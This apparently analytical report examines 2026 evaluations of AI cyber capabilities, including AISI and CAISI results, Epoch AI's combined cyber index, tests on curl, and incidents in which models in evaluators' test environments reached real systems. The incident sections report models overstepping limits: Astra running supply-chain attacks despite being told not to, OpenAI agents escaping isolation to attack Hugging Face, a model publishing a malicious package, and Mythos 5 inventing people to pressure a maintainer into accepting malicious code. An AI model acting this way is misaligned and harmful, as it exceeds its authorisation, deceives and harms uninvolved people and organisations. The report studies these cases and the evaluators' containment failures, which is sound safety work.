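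AISI published its own account on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary omits the comparison with Sol, so people who read only the card would not learn that Astra, the newer model, did worse than Sol on this test. AISI may not have finished the comparison when OpenAI published the card on 3 September.

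The two rates for Astra can't come from the same runs. Out of 499 runs, 145 attacks would give 29.1% and 146 would give 29.3%, so 29.2% is impossible. Sol's 6.3% doesn't fit 499 or 500 runs either. Both percentages fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, although other totals are possible. AISI probably ran a later version of the test, perhaps with different scenarios or settings, or a different checkpoint. Help Net Security gives no run counts, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

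Astra nearly always obeyed an explicit limit, so anyone who uses it for security work has good reason to state the limits clearly. That doesn't excuse the other 60 runs by OpenAI's own standard, although the company could argue that the lower rate under clearer instructions is the one that matters. In describing its planted-flag test, OpenAI writes that a well-aligned model "should just know" that some actions are inappropriate, even when nobody has forbidden them.

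Astra could still behave better than Sol on OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's, because the tests present different temptations. OpenAI says it penalised cheating during training, and attacking the test's own infrastructure for a hidden flag resembles cheating. Astra may not have treated an attack on outside software in the same way. The number of completed attacks also depends on skill as well as willingness, so Sol could have completed fewer because it was less able to finish them, even if it tried as often. A difference in skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate.

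Both sets of results are weakened by the possibility that Astra noticed it was being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its work. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and a model that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake is less dangerous than the rate suggests. OpenAI's planted-flag test has a related problem, because Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says the absence of attacks in that test is limited evidence about other situations.

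Models' behaviour in real environments gives some reason not to dismiss AISI's result as play-acting. In its own incident of July 2026, AISI identified 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, some of them against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI also acknowledges in its card that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. This evidence does not show how often Astra would do the same outside a simulation.

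### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and US models

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, tests some American models before release. OpenAI gave CAISI the same two kinds of GPT-5.5 checkpoint that it gave AISI. CAISI found that the model beat earlier GPT models on a set of CTFs and on a test of finding flaws. Its experts also worked with the model directly, switching to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the launch version refused. They saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas AISI saw GPT-5.5 complete a range that GPT-5.3-Codex had not. The different methods could explain this, since an expert who steers a model through separate tasks may not notice that it has become better at finishing a long attack alone.

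CAISI's better-known work compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four leading US models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and NIST says the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It improved on earlier *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, but NIST reports that it still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber tasks.

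Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. AISI tested the same model and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

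These estimates are compatible because CAISI's figure combines many kinds of ability, while AISI's covers only cyber. AISI also warned that the narrower gap may not last, and said its result did not predict whether future open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. The tests included ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the leading US models did so on 20.

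ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that the overall ExploitBench scores were closer, at 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading US models. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score almost a third of the marks without completing a single exploit. The count of complete exploits is probably the first figure to check when assessing the risk of working attacks, though partial progress may be more useful for forecasting what the next model can do.

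On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the range in one of ten attempts. Its average was close to Opus 4.6's 16 steps in AISI's April results. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help once it had access to the network. AISI had used the same words about Mythos Preview three months earlier. The wording reflects the weakness of the simulated network and can apply to a model that succeeds in one or three of ten attempts, so models described this way may differ in ability.

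CAISI has also tracked US and Chinese models since early 2025 on a scale based on Elo, the rating system used in chess. Both countries' models are improving, but the Chinese models still score lower.

CAISI does not depend on any developer for income, but a finding that US models are ahead suits its parent organisation, NIST, which describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. There is no evidence that this affected the results, and it is less of a concern for the Kimi K3 evaluation, which had a British partner. Outsiders with enough computing power can also check part of the comparison by running a published Chinese open-weight model on ExploitBench, which is public, but they cannot access The Last Ones or the most restricted US models.

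## Combining different cyber tests on one scale

Each evaluator runs its own tests on whichever models it can get, so the results often have gaps. For example, AISI did not name a Mythos model in its Zero Energy results, and OpenAI has published scores on its own cyber ranges only for its own models. If enough models have been run on several of the tests, a statistical method can link the tests and put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI did this with cyber tests in June 2026 to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's capabilities.

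### How a shared model links two tests

The method draws on item response theory, a tool from educational testing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI. Each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

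1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and three hypothetical models. Cedar has taken one test, Oak has taken the other, and Elm has taken both.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
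|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 50% | Not taken |
| Elm | 80% | 30% |
| Oak | Not taken | 60% |

Under the formula, a score *s* means that *C* − *D* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*α*. If Cedar's ability is set at 0, its 50% score puts the difficulty of test 1 at 0 too, and Elm's 80% puts Elm's ability at ln 4, or 1.39. Elm scored only 30% on test 2, so that test's difficulty is 0.85 above Elm's ability, at 2.23. Oak scored 60% on test 2, which puts its ability 0.41 above the test's difficulty, at 2.64. Oak would therefore score about 93% on test 1, and Cedar about 10% on test 2. Comparing only the raw scores, 50% for Cedar and 60% for Oak, would have hidden nearly all of the gap between them.

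Oak's lead over Cedar depends heavily on Elm's score. If Elm would have scored 40% instead of 30% with better tools, the lead falls from 2.64 to 2.20. The lead also depends on the slopes. It would be 2.01 with a slope of 2 on test 2, but three models are too few to estimate a slope. Ho and colleagues fitted abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They dropped any model with three or fewer results. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of its five authors.

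Scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about a model's ability, because a wide range of abilities would produce them. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to estimate the size of this effect. On one mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% locates an AI model on Epoch AI's general scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points.

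### The Cyber-ECI of June 2026

Epoch AI had already published a general index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the cyber version, Timothée Chauvin and Epoch AI's researchers gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the series in which they published the result represents its authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's.

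They fitted a straight line to the cyber scores since early 2025 and measured how far above it new models scored. If the index normally rises one point a month, a model seven points above the line is seven months ahead of trend. The stronger April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

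Both intervals exclude zero, so the data support a jump for each model. They are weaker evidence for the size of the difference between the two models, since both intervals include leads of 3 to 5 months. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents the current method, calculates intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample from each model's own test results, allowing repeats, and refitting the model's ability each time. This accounts for chance in which tests a model took, but not for errors that affect all of them.

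The documentation also warns against using the domain scales to compare long-run rates of progress, because Epoch AI stretches each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A one-off jump can still show up, but it is harder to tell whether it marks the start of a faster trend. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

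Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the trend in AISI's time horizons. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the index includes AISI's CTFs and ranges.

### Choices behind the index

The formula assumes that a perfect model could score 100%. Some benchmarks contain tasks that nobody can solve, so Epoch AI had to choose a ceiling for them, such as 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. A lower ceiling widens the gaps between models' estimated abilities. With a slope of 1, two models with raw scores of 20% and 40% differ in ability by 0.98 if the ceiling is 100%, by 1.28 if it is 65%, and by 1.79 if it is 50%. Epoch AI says its results are not sensitive to the ExploitGym ceiling as long as it is at least 50%, presumably because other tests limit the effect. It is less confident about CyberGym and suspects that the true ceiling is below 95%.

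Treating OpenAI's old and rebuilt CTF setups as separate tests also removes a link between its older and newer models. Models up to o3 took the old version and models from GPT-5 onwards took the new one, so other tests have to connect the two generations.

Epoch AI read several scores off published charts, including AISI's CTF results and XBOW's. A one-point misreading has little effect on the ability implied by a score in the middle of the curve, but about ten times as much between 97% and 98%. The fitting method limits this effect because it minimises errors in scores rather than in abilities. A nearly perfect score therefore has little influence on the estimated ability of a model that also has results on harder tests.

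Many of the remaining scores come from developers. OpenAI supplied its own results on CVE-Bench, its CTFs and its ranges. Mythos Preview's biggest gains came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, the last of which Anthropic built. Epoch AI entered a SCONE-Bench score of 100% based on Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Other choices worked against the model. For example, Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

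How Epoch AI counts the tests may also matter, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's documentation referred to 34 additional cyber benchmarks. The June list reaches exactly 34 if each AISI tier, each AISI range, both OpenAI CTF setups and each of OpenAI's 15 ranges count separately. The match could be a coincidence, but if Epoch AI does count this way, 15 of the 34 entries are OpenAI's private ranges.

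### One ability, and differences that average out

A single number per model makes sense only if models that are good at one cyber test tend to be good at the others. Ho and colleagues found that this mostly holds for general benchmarks, with exceptions that vary by company. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Models from different companies could likewise be strong at different cyber skills. The Cyber-ECI has one benchmark explicitly about defence and none that cleanly measures how well models find flaws in source code, so it is best read as an index of how well they attack known or planted weaknesses.

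The other assumption is that differences in setup average out. Some differences are harmless. For example, OpenAI scores its ranges by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. This only makes the test easier, and the fitted difficulty accounts for that as long as every model had 16 attempts. Differences are a problem when models took the same test under different conditions, as may have happened on CyScenarioBench if each company's models faced different scenarios.

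If such differences are random, using more tests reduces the error. Suppose each test's setup raises or lowers apparent ability by about 0.5 units, independently of the others. Across 16 equally informative tests, the typical error falls to about 0.13 units.

Suppose one developer always puts more effort than its rivals into eliciting its model's capabilities, with better harnesses and more tuning, and this raises the model's measured ability by 0.5 units on every test. On a test with a slope of 1 where an equally able rival model scores 50%, its model would score 62%. Averaging across tests would not reduce this advantage, and adding tests would narrow the interval around the result, making readers more confident in a false lead. The rival's score may be the misleading one, however, since a determined attacker would also work to elicit the model's full capabilities.

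Tests run by outsiders in a common harness can reveal the problem. If half the tests came from outsiders, the false lead would drop to about 0.25 units, and the favoured model would score above its curve on its developer's tests and below it on the others. For the general index, Epoch AI guards against selective reporting by using tests it runs itself and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI ran none of the cyber tests on the June list itself, though it recalculated most ExploitBench scores from the original runs.

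Ho and colleagues ran a related check on general benchmarks, estimating models' abilities separately from benchmarks that major developers had reported and from benchmarks that none had. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or two to three months of progress at the rate the paper estimates, but chance could explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published the same check for cyber. Unequal elicitation is unlikely to account for all of Mythos Preview's lead, since AISI ran the cyber ranges where the model made some of its largest gains.

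### What happened at curl

Testing AI tools on real software provides a check that does not depend on benchmark scores. One example is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers scanned it with several AI products, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

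In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl and sent the maintainers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. They judged three others to be false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the fifth to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing", but acknowledged that it might do better on other code.

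Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. Curl's later vulnerability counts make it doubtful that little was left to find. By the end of May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Some may have entered the code after the scan, but probably not most, so the scan seems to have missed flaws that other people and tools later found. Like any failure, this is weak evidence about the model's limits, because Stenberg did not run the scan himself and does not report its budget or number of attempts.

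Anthropic's later results on curl were mixed. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a high-severity flaw, one of the worst in curl in a long time. In November, curl received 45 more vulnerability reports from the scanner. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The maintainers had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmation rate. Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the scanner uses, so it is unclear whether either result reflects Mythos's abilities.

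### AISLE's claim about small models

AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find software flaws, argued that Mythos was less special than it looked. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when AISLE isolated the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to them. But a model that can recognise a flaw in a short extract may not find it in a million lines of code.

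A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* adds that AISLE's set of models spotted the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases but also raised false alarms in 12 out of 18. At those rates, a search through 10,000 pieces of code with ten real flaws would flag all ten and about 6,660 harmless pieces, all of which someone would have to check.

AISLE has better evidence for its complete system, which combines models with expert knowledge and human review. Stenberg credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. Fort says in a comment on *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated? Yes and No* that six of AISLE's discoveries came after the Mythos scan. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle of the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE has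 a commercial interest in these comparisons, and the totals depend on how long each company searched. AISLE's discoveries still show that a good system can find serious flaws without Mythos.

### Why spending confounds the rise in recorded flaws

Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI collected their reports:

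- Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks credited frontier models, including OpenAI's, with a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.
- Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview chain minor bugs into serious exploits.
- AWS called it better than earlier models and said it had found further ways to strengthen well-tested code.

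These companies received free use of the model, and Epoch AI cautions against treating them as neutral.

The number of publicly recorded security flaws rose at the same time. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in the public CVE list, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 1,550 for June, more than three times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement.

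The number of flaws found depends on how much people search as well as how good their tools are. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, and OpenAI launched a similar effort. If companies search five times as much code with a model no better than the old one, they will still find many more flaws. The rise in flaws found therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from Mythos Preview.

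curl offers a hint that much of it did not. Its security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate by May, and Stenberg dates the flood of good AI-assisted reports to about March, before Anthropic announced the model. Separating skill from spending would require running an older and a newer model on the same frozen code with the same budget, then counting the flaws that maintainers confirm and the hours they spend checking.

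### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic claimed a large improvement both in finding vulnerabilities and in developing exploits for them. An attacker starting from nothing needs both skills, but the evidence for the two claims differs greatly in quality.

The Cyber-ECI and AISI's ranges both point to a large advance in exploiting flaws, although the 7-month figure is uncertain. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws. The closest was a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find flaws in open-source software and can then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. That is a real gap, but it comes from the developer's own test, and triggering a crash requires some skill at exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

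Finding flaws is also easier to divide among many people than writing a long exploit, because each step of the exploit depends on the last. Many people searching a codebase in parallel with weaker models may together find what one stronger model would. Defenders can often patch a flaw without exploiting it, so a modest gain in finding flaws may matter more to them than a large gain in exploiting them.

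Skill at exploiting flaws can still help a model find them, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at discovery mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. The curl evidence supports the claim about false alarms better than the one about severity. The May report listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms, but the maintainers rejected four of the five vulnerabilities it reported. In November they agreed that 41 of the scanner's 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five of those were vulnerabilities.

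## Failures in evaluators' test environments in 2026

An index like Epoch AI's depends on evaluators having run their tests under the conditions they reported. In the summer of 2026, Irregular and AISI each found that models had acted outside the test environment in some of its cyber tests. Irregular had accidentally left an environment connected to the internet, and models from four developers reached real systems through it. AISI had connected its environment on purpose, and two models used the connection for actions that weren't part of the test, some against real people.

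### What happened and when

The table lists the known cases, with dates where the companies have published them. It also includes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose in OpenAI's own testing, so that readers don't confuse it with the others.

| When | Who ran the test | What happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Irregular | A fourth Anthropic case, found later than the other three | September |
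| May | Irregular | Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies | 18 September |
| Early July | Irregular | Meta's unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw and changed a website's database | Early August |
| Before late July | Irregular | Anthropic models reached systems at three organisations | End of July |
| Before late July | Irregular | An OpenAI model exploited a real website | 4 August |
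| July | OpenAI | OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test and attacked Hugging Face | July |
| 25 to 28 July | AISI | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions | 4 August |

In the OpenAI case, Irregular was running capture-the-flag-style exercises and had told the models that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) explains that the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, so the model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Similar mix-ups happened with Anthropic's models. Irregular normally checks that its invented companies don't exist, and it attributed the missed match to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

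After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and at first reported three incidents, in six of those runs. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that one model reached a production database with hundreds of rows. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was available. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

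AISI's case was different because the models were meant to have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that used seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It did not tell the models what they were allowed to do online. In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

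In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The escape is a reason for concern about how developers contain their models, but it is not evidence about the reliability of outside evaluators.

### One supplier's fault at four developers

Irregular has confirmed that the cases at all four developers came from the same issue. Constantin argues that they are therefore mostly evidence about a supplier that configured one environment badly. They would have been alarming evidence about the models if four companies had separately lost control of four models.

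Sharing an evaluator also makes it less likely that a serious configuration error affects any developer in a given year, but a single error can then affect all of them at once. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of making such an error in a year. If four developers each use a different evaluator, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, and the chance that all four are is about six in a million. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5%.

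Faults in test environments can weaken outside testing as a check, because evaluators usually stop work while they repair them. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, and AISI separately paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, both while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. Irregular had results on Astra ready for the launch on 3 September, so its pause was fairly short for that client. AISI did not resume most of its evaluation work until about four weeks after the launch, though it had used a simulated internet to test whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope.

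### What the faults may have done to scores

An open internet connection can raise or lower a model's score. A model that can look things up may solve tasks that it couldn't have solved in isolation. But if it attacks a real website instead of the test target, it won't find the evaluator's flag there, and an automatic grader will record a failure.

According to SC Media, the model solved its capture-the-flag challenge by publishing the malicious package. If the grader checked only for the flag, it would have given the model full credit for a method that a closed environment would have prevented.

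Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, too few to noticeably affect an average score. But Anthropic was counting only runs in which a model reached a real system. A model could also have used the connection to read documentation or look up a known flaw, which would harm nobody but could still change its score. For example, suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs with the connection open. If the model would have succeeded in 300 of them in isolation, and succeeds in another 100 with information from the web, its score rises from 30% to 40% without any incident.

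The effect on scores therefore depends on how many runs had the open connection, and neither Irregular nor its clients appear to have published that number. None of them appears to have withdrawn a published score or rerun the tests behind it because of the fault. SC Media mentions that Irregular has worked on revalidating its environments, but that mainly protects future tests.

Irregular's September test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest thing to a rerun. Sol scored slightly lower on the Atomic suite than it had in mid-2026. If Sol had benefited from an open connection in the earlier tests, a repaired environment might explain the drop. This explanation is speculative. CyberScoop names Sol among the models involved in Irregular's incidents, but OpenAI names it only in connection with AISI's. Irregular has also traced the fault to one evaluation scenario, which may be unrelated to the Atomic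 suite.

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. Such a mistake may cause a model to give up on a task it could have solved, or to break rules it would otherwise have followed. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because it also appeared in runs where the model had the information it needed.

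The runs also affected each other. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The usual statistical methods treat runs as independent, so they can give badly wrong results here. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35, with both of Sol's actions in the same run. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that split, which would normally be fairly good evidence of a difference between two models. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so its nine affected runs are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

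The test environment made the attack on the open-source project possible, but later replays showed that the choice of model had a large effect on whether it happened. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the transcript from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Kumari adds that, in AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 often carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The 83% applies only to replays from that one point with safeguards off, and doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would reach such a point in ordinary use.

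A configuration error can distort a result without endangering anyone. When AISI reported scores from its Zero Energy range in December, it also disclosed that a network error had given the models a shortcut, so readers could take the shortcut into account.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular told the relevant developers about the fault in late July, but the details became public gradually over the next seven weeks. OpenAI published its account six days after Irregular's notice, while Google's case did not become public until mid-September. During that time, Constantin notes, the press treated the cases as separate breakouts by different models.

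Evaluators and developers both had reasons to say little. An evaluator depends on its reputation for handling dangerous models safely, and a developer that admits its model broke into someone's systems may face legal claims. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch, but none of them answered. The delay also has more innocent explanations. Irregular was still auditing its tests in early August, and Anthropic reported its fourth case only in September, after its first review had missed it or left it out.

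Irregular's explanation has changed little. It says there was a single problem, that it fixed the problem and notified the people affected, and that the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. At an event in London on 3 November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He also said the fix was straightforward and that Irregular made it "during the same day where everything happened".

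That last claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. The known cases run from January to early July, so if they share one cause, the fault either lasted about six months or kept recurring. Lahav may have meant the day Irregular discovered it, but then Irregular, whose job is to find security flaws, would have missed one in its own systems for about half a year.

Critics mostly object to how little Irregular has explained. Bloomberg points out that Lahav's 11,000-word August post on the future of AI security left out the specifics of what went wrong. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that some people have called the company's account "marketing spin". Martin also found a conflict between Irregular's spokesperson, who said the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", and Anthropic, which described its model going to "extensive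 lengths" to publish the malicious package.

Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This seems unlikely, even though a frightening story can help sell a cyber model. The companies would have had to risk legal trouble for publicity, and Irregular's account makes the models sound less impressive.

Irregular and its critics hold similar views on whether the incidents were avoidable. Irregular wrote that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Andrew Schoka, head of the AI security startup Hardshell, said that testers should always overestimate a model's abilities and use several layers of protection. By that standard, Irregular's environment was poorly designed as well as misconfigured, because a single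 mistake was enough to give the models access to the open internet.

### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic paused the affected evaluations while it added safeguards, The Indian Express reported in early August. Some testing on Irregular's tasks had probably resumed by November, when Anthropic discussed CyScenarioBench scores on its launch page for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it identifies high-risk evaluations, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run. It also said it would clarify how evaluators should report incidents, and bring national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers together to agree on safer practices. These changes would give developers more influence over outside tests. That may be reasonable when the aim is to protect bystanders,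 but rules about scope and monitoring could also limit what evaluators can find.

In its August post-mortem, Irregular said it would document its test setups better, improve its monitoring of logs, plan for models that misbehave, and share information faster. It also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. By 3 November, the company had not given a publication date, according to EconoTimes.

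AISI made more specific commitments. It promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they run, and change how it designs them. Its general security monitoring had detected the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, and staff had contained it within about an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said in response to the incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made all three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI called this the first phase.

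Later that month, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The repairs had held up testing, and so had the Trump administration, which had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting access to such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

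AISI also said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR's review would be a useful check, because AISI's account of the incident is otherwise another self-report.

Evaluators still disagree with some of their critics about whether to allow any internet access. Irregular argues that it is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. AISI now requires staff to justify access each time and is building controls that limit where a model can connect. Filtering the connection reduces the danger but adds a setting that can affect the score. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". An instruction to stay offline, or a model's belief that it is offline, doesn't meet that requirement.

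### A record of how each run was set up

When an evaluator discovers a fault, its clients need to know which of their runs used the faulty setup. The commentary in SC Media argues that many evaluators couldn't easily tell them. Logs expire, the people who run a test may not manage the harness, and someone may change a setting without recording which runs used it.

The dated record described earlier, with the network rules and other settings for each run, is the commentary's main remedy. It would also note the list of permitted targets and whether several clients shared the same systems. The commentary then proposes two additions to evaluation contracts:

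- An evaluator would have to tell a client about any serious fault in a system that the client's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during another company's test.
- A client could ask the evaluator to check its past runs against the faulty setup and report the result.

Contracts usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own test. Under the proposed terms, Irregular would have had to warn each affected client once it found the fault, whether or not that client's model had attacked anyone. Each client would also have learned which of its scores to treat with caution.

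The record would need to show the settings actually in force. Irregular believed its environment was closed, so a record copied from the test plan would have listed "no internet access" for every affected run. As a simple safeguard, the evaluator's software could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment at the start of each run and save the result. If the attempt succeeded when it should have failed, the software could stop the run before the model started. The software would need to repeat the check during long runs to catch a connection that opened partway through.

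These records would mainly help evaluators and their clients. Outside readers would benefit only if the developer also stated in its system card how many of the runs behind a score had passed the check, and corrected the score if a fault was found later.

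## What laws, codes and pledges require of outside evaluation

A developer whose system card omitted how many runs had passed such a check would probably not break any rule. The European Union already expects outsiders to test the most capable models before release. From 2028, Illinois will require outsiders to check whether large developers follow their own safety rules, which is different from testing the models. Most other laws and pledges either set standards for evaluators whom nobody is required to hire or rely on developers to keep their word.

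### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are classed as carrying *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice mentioned earlier gives developers one way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

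The code's European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names large-scale cyberattacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Before releasing a model, the signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, its benchmark scores for the risk can't be meaningfully higher than the older model's.
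- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

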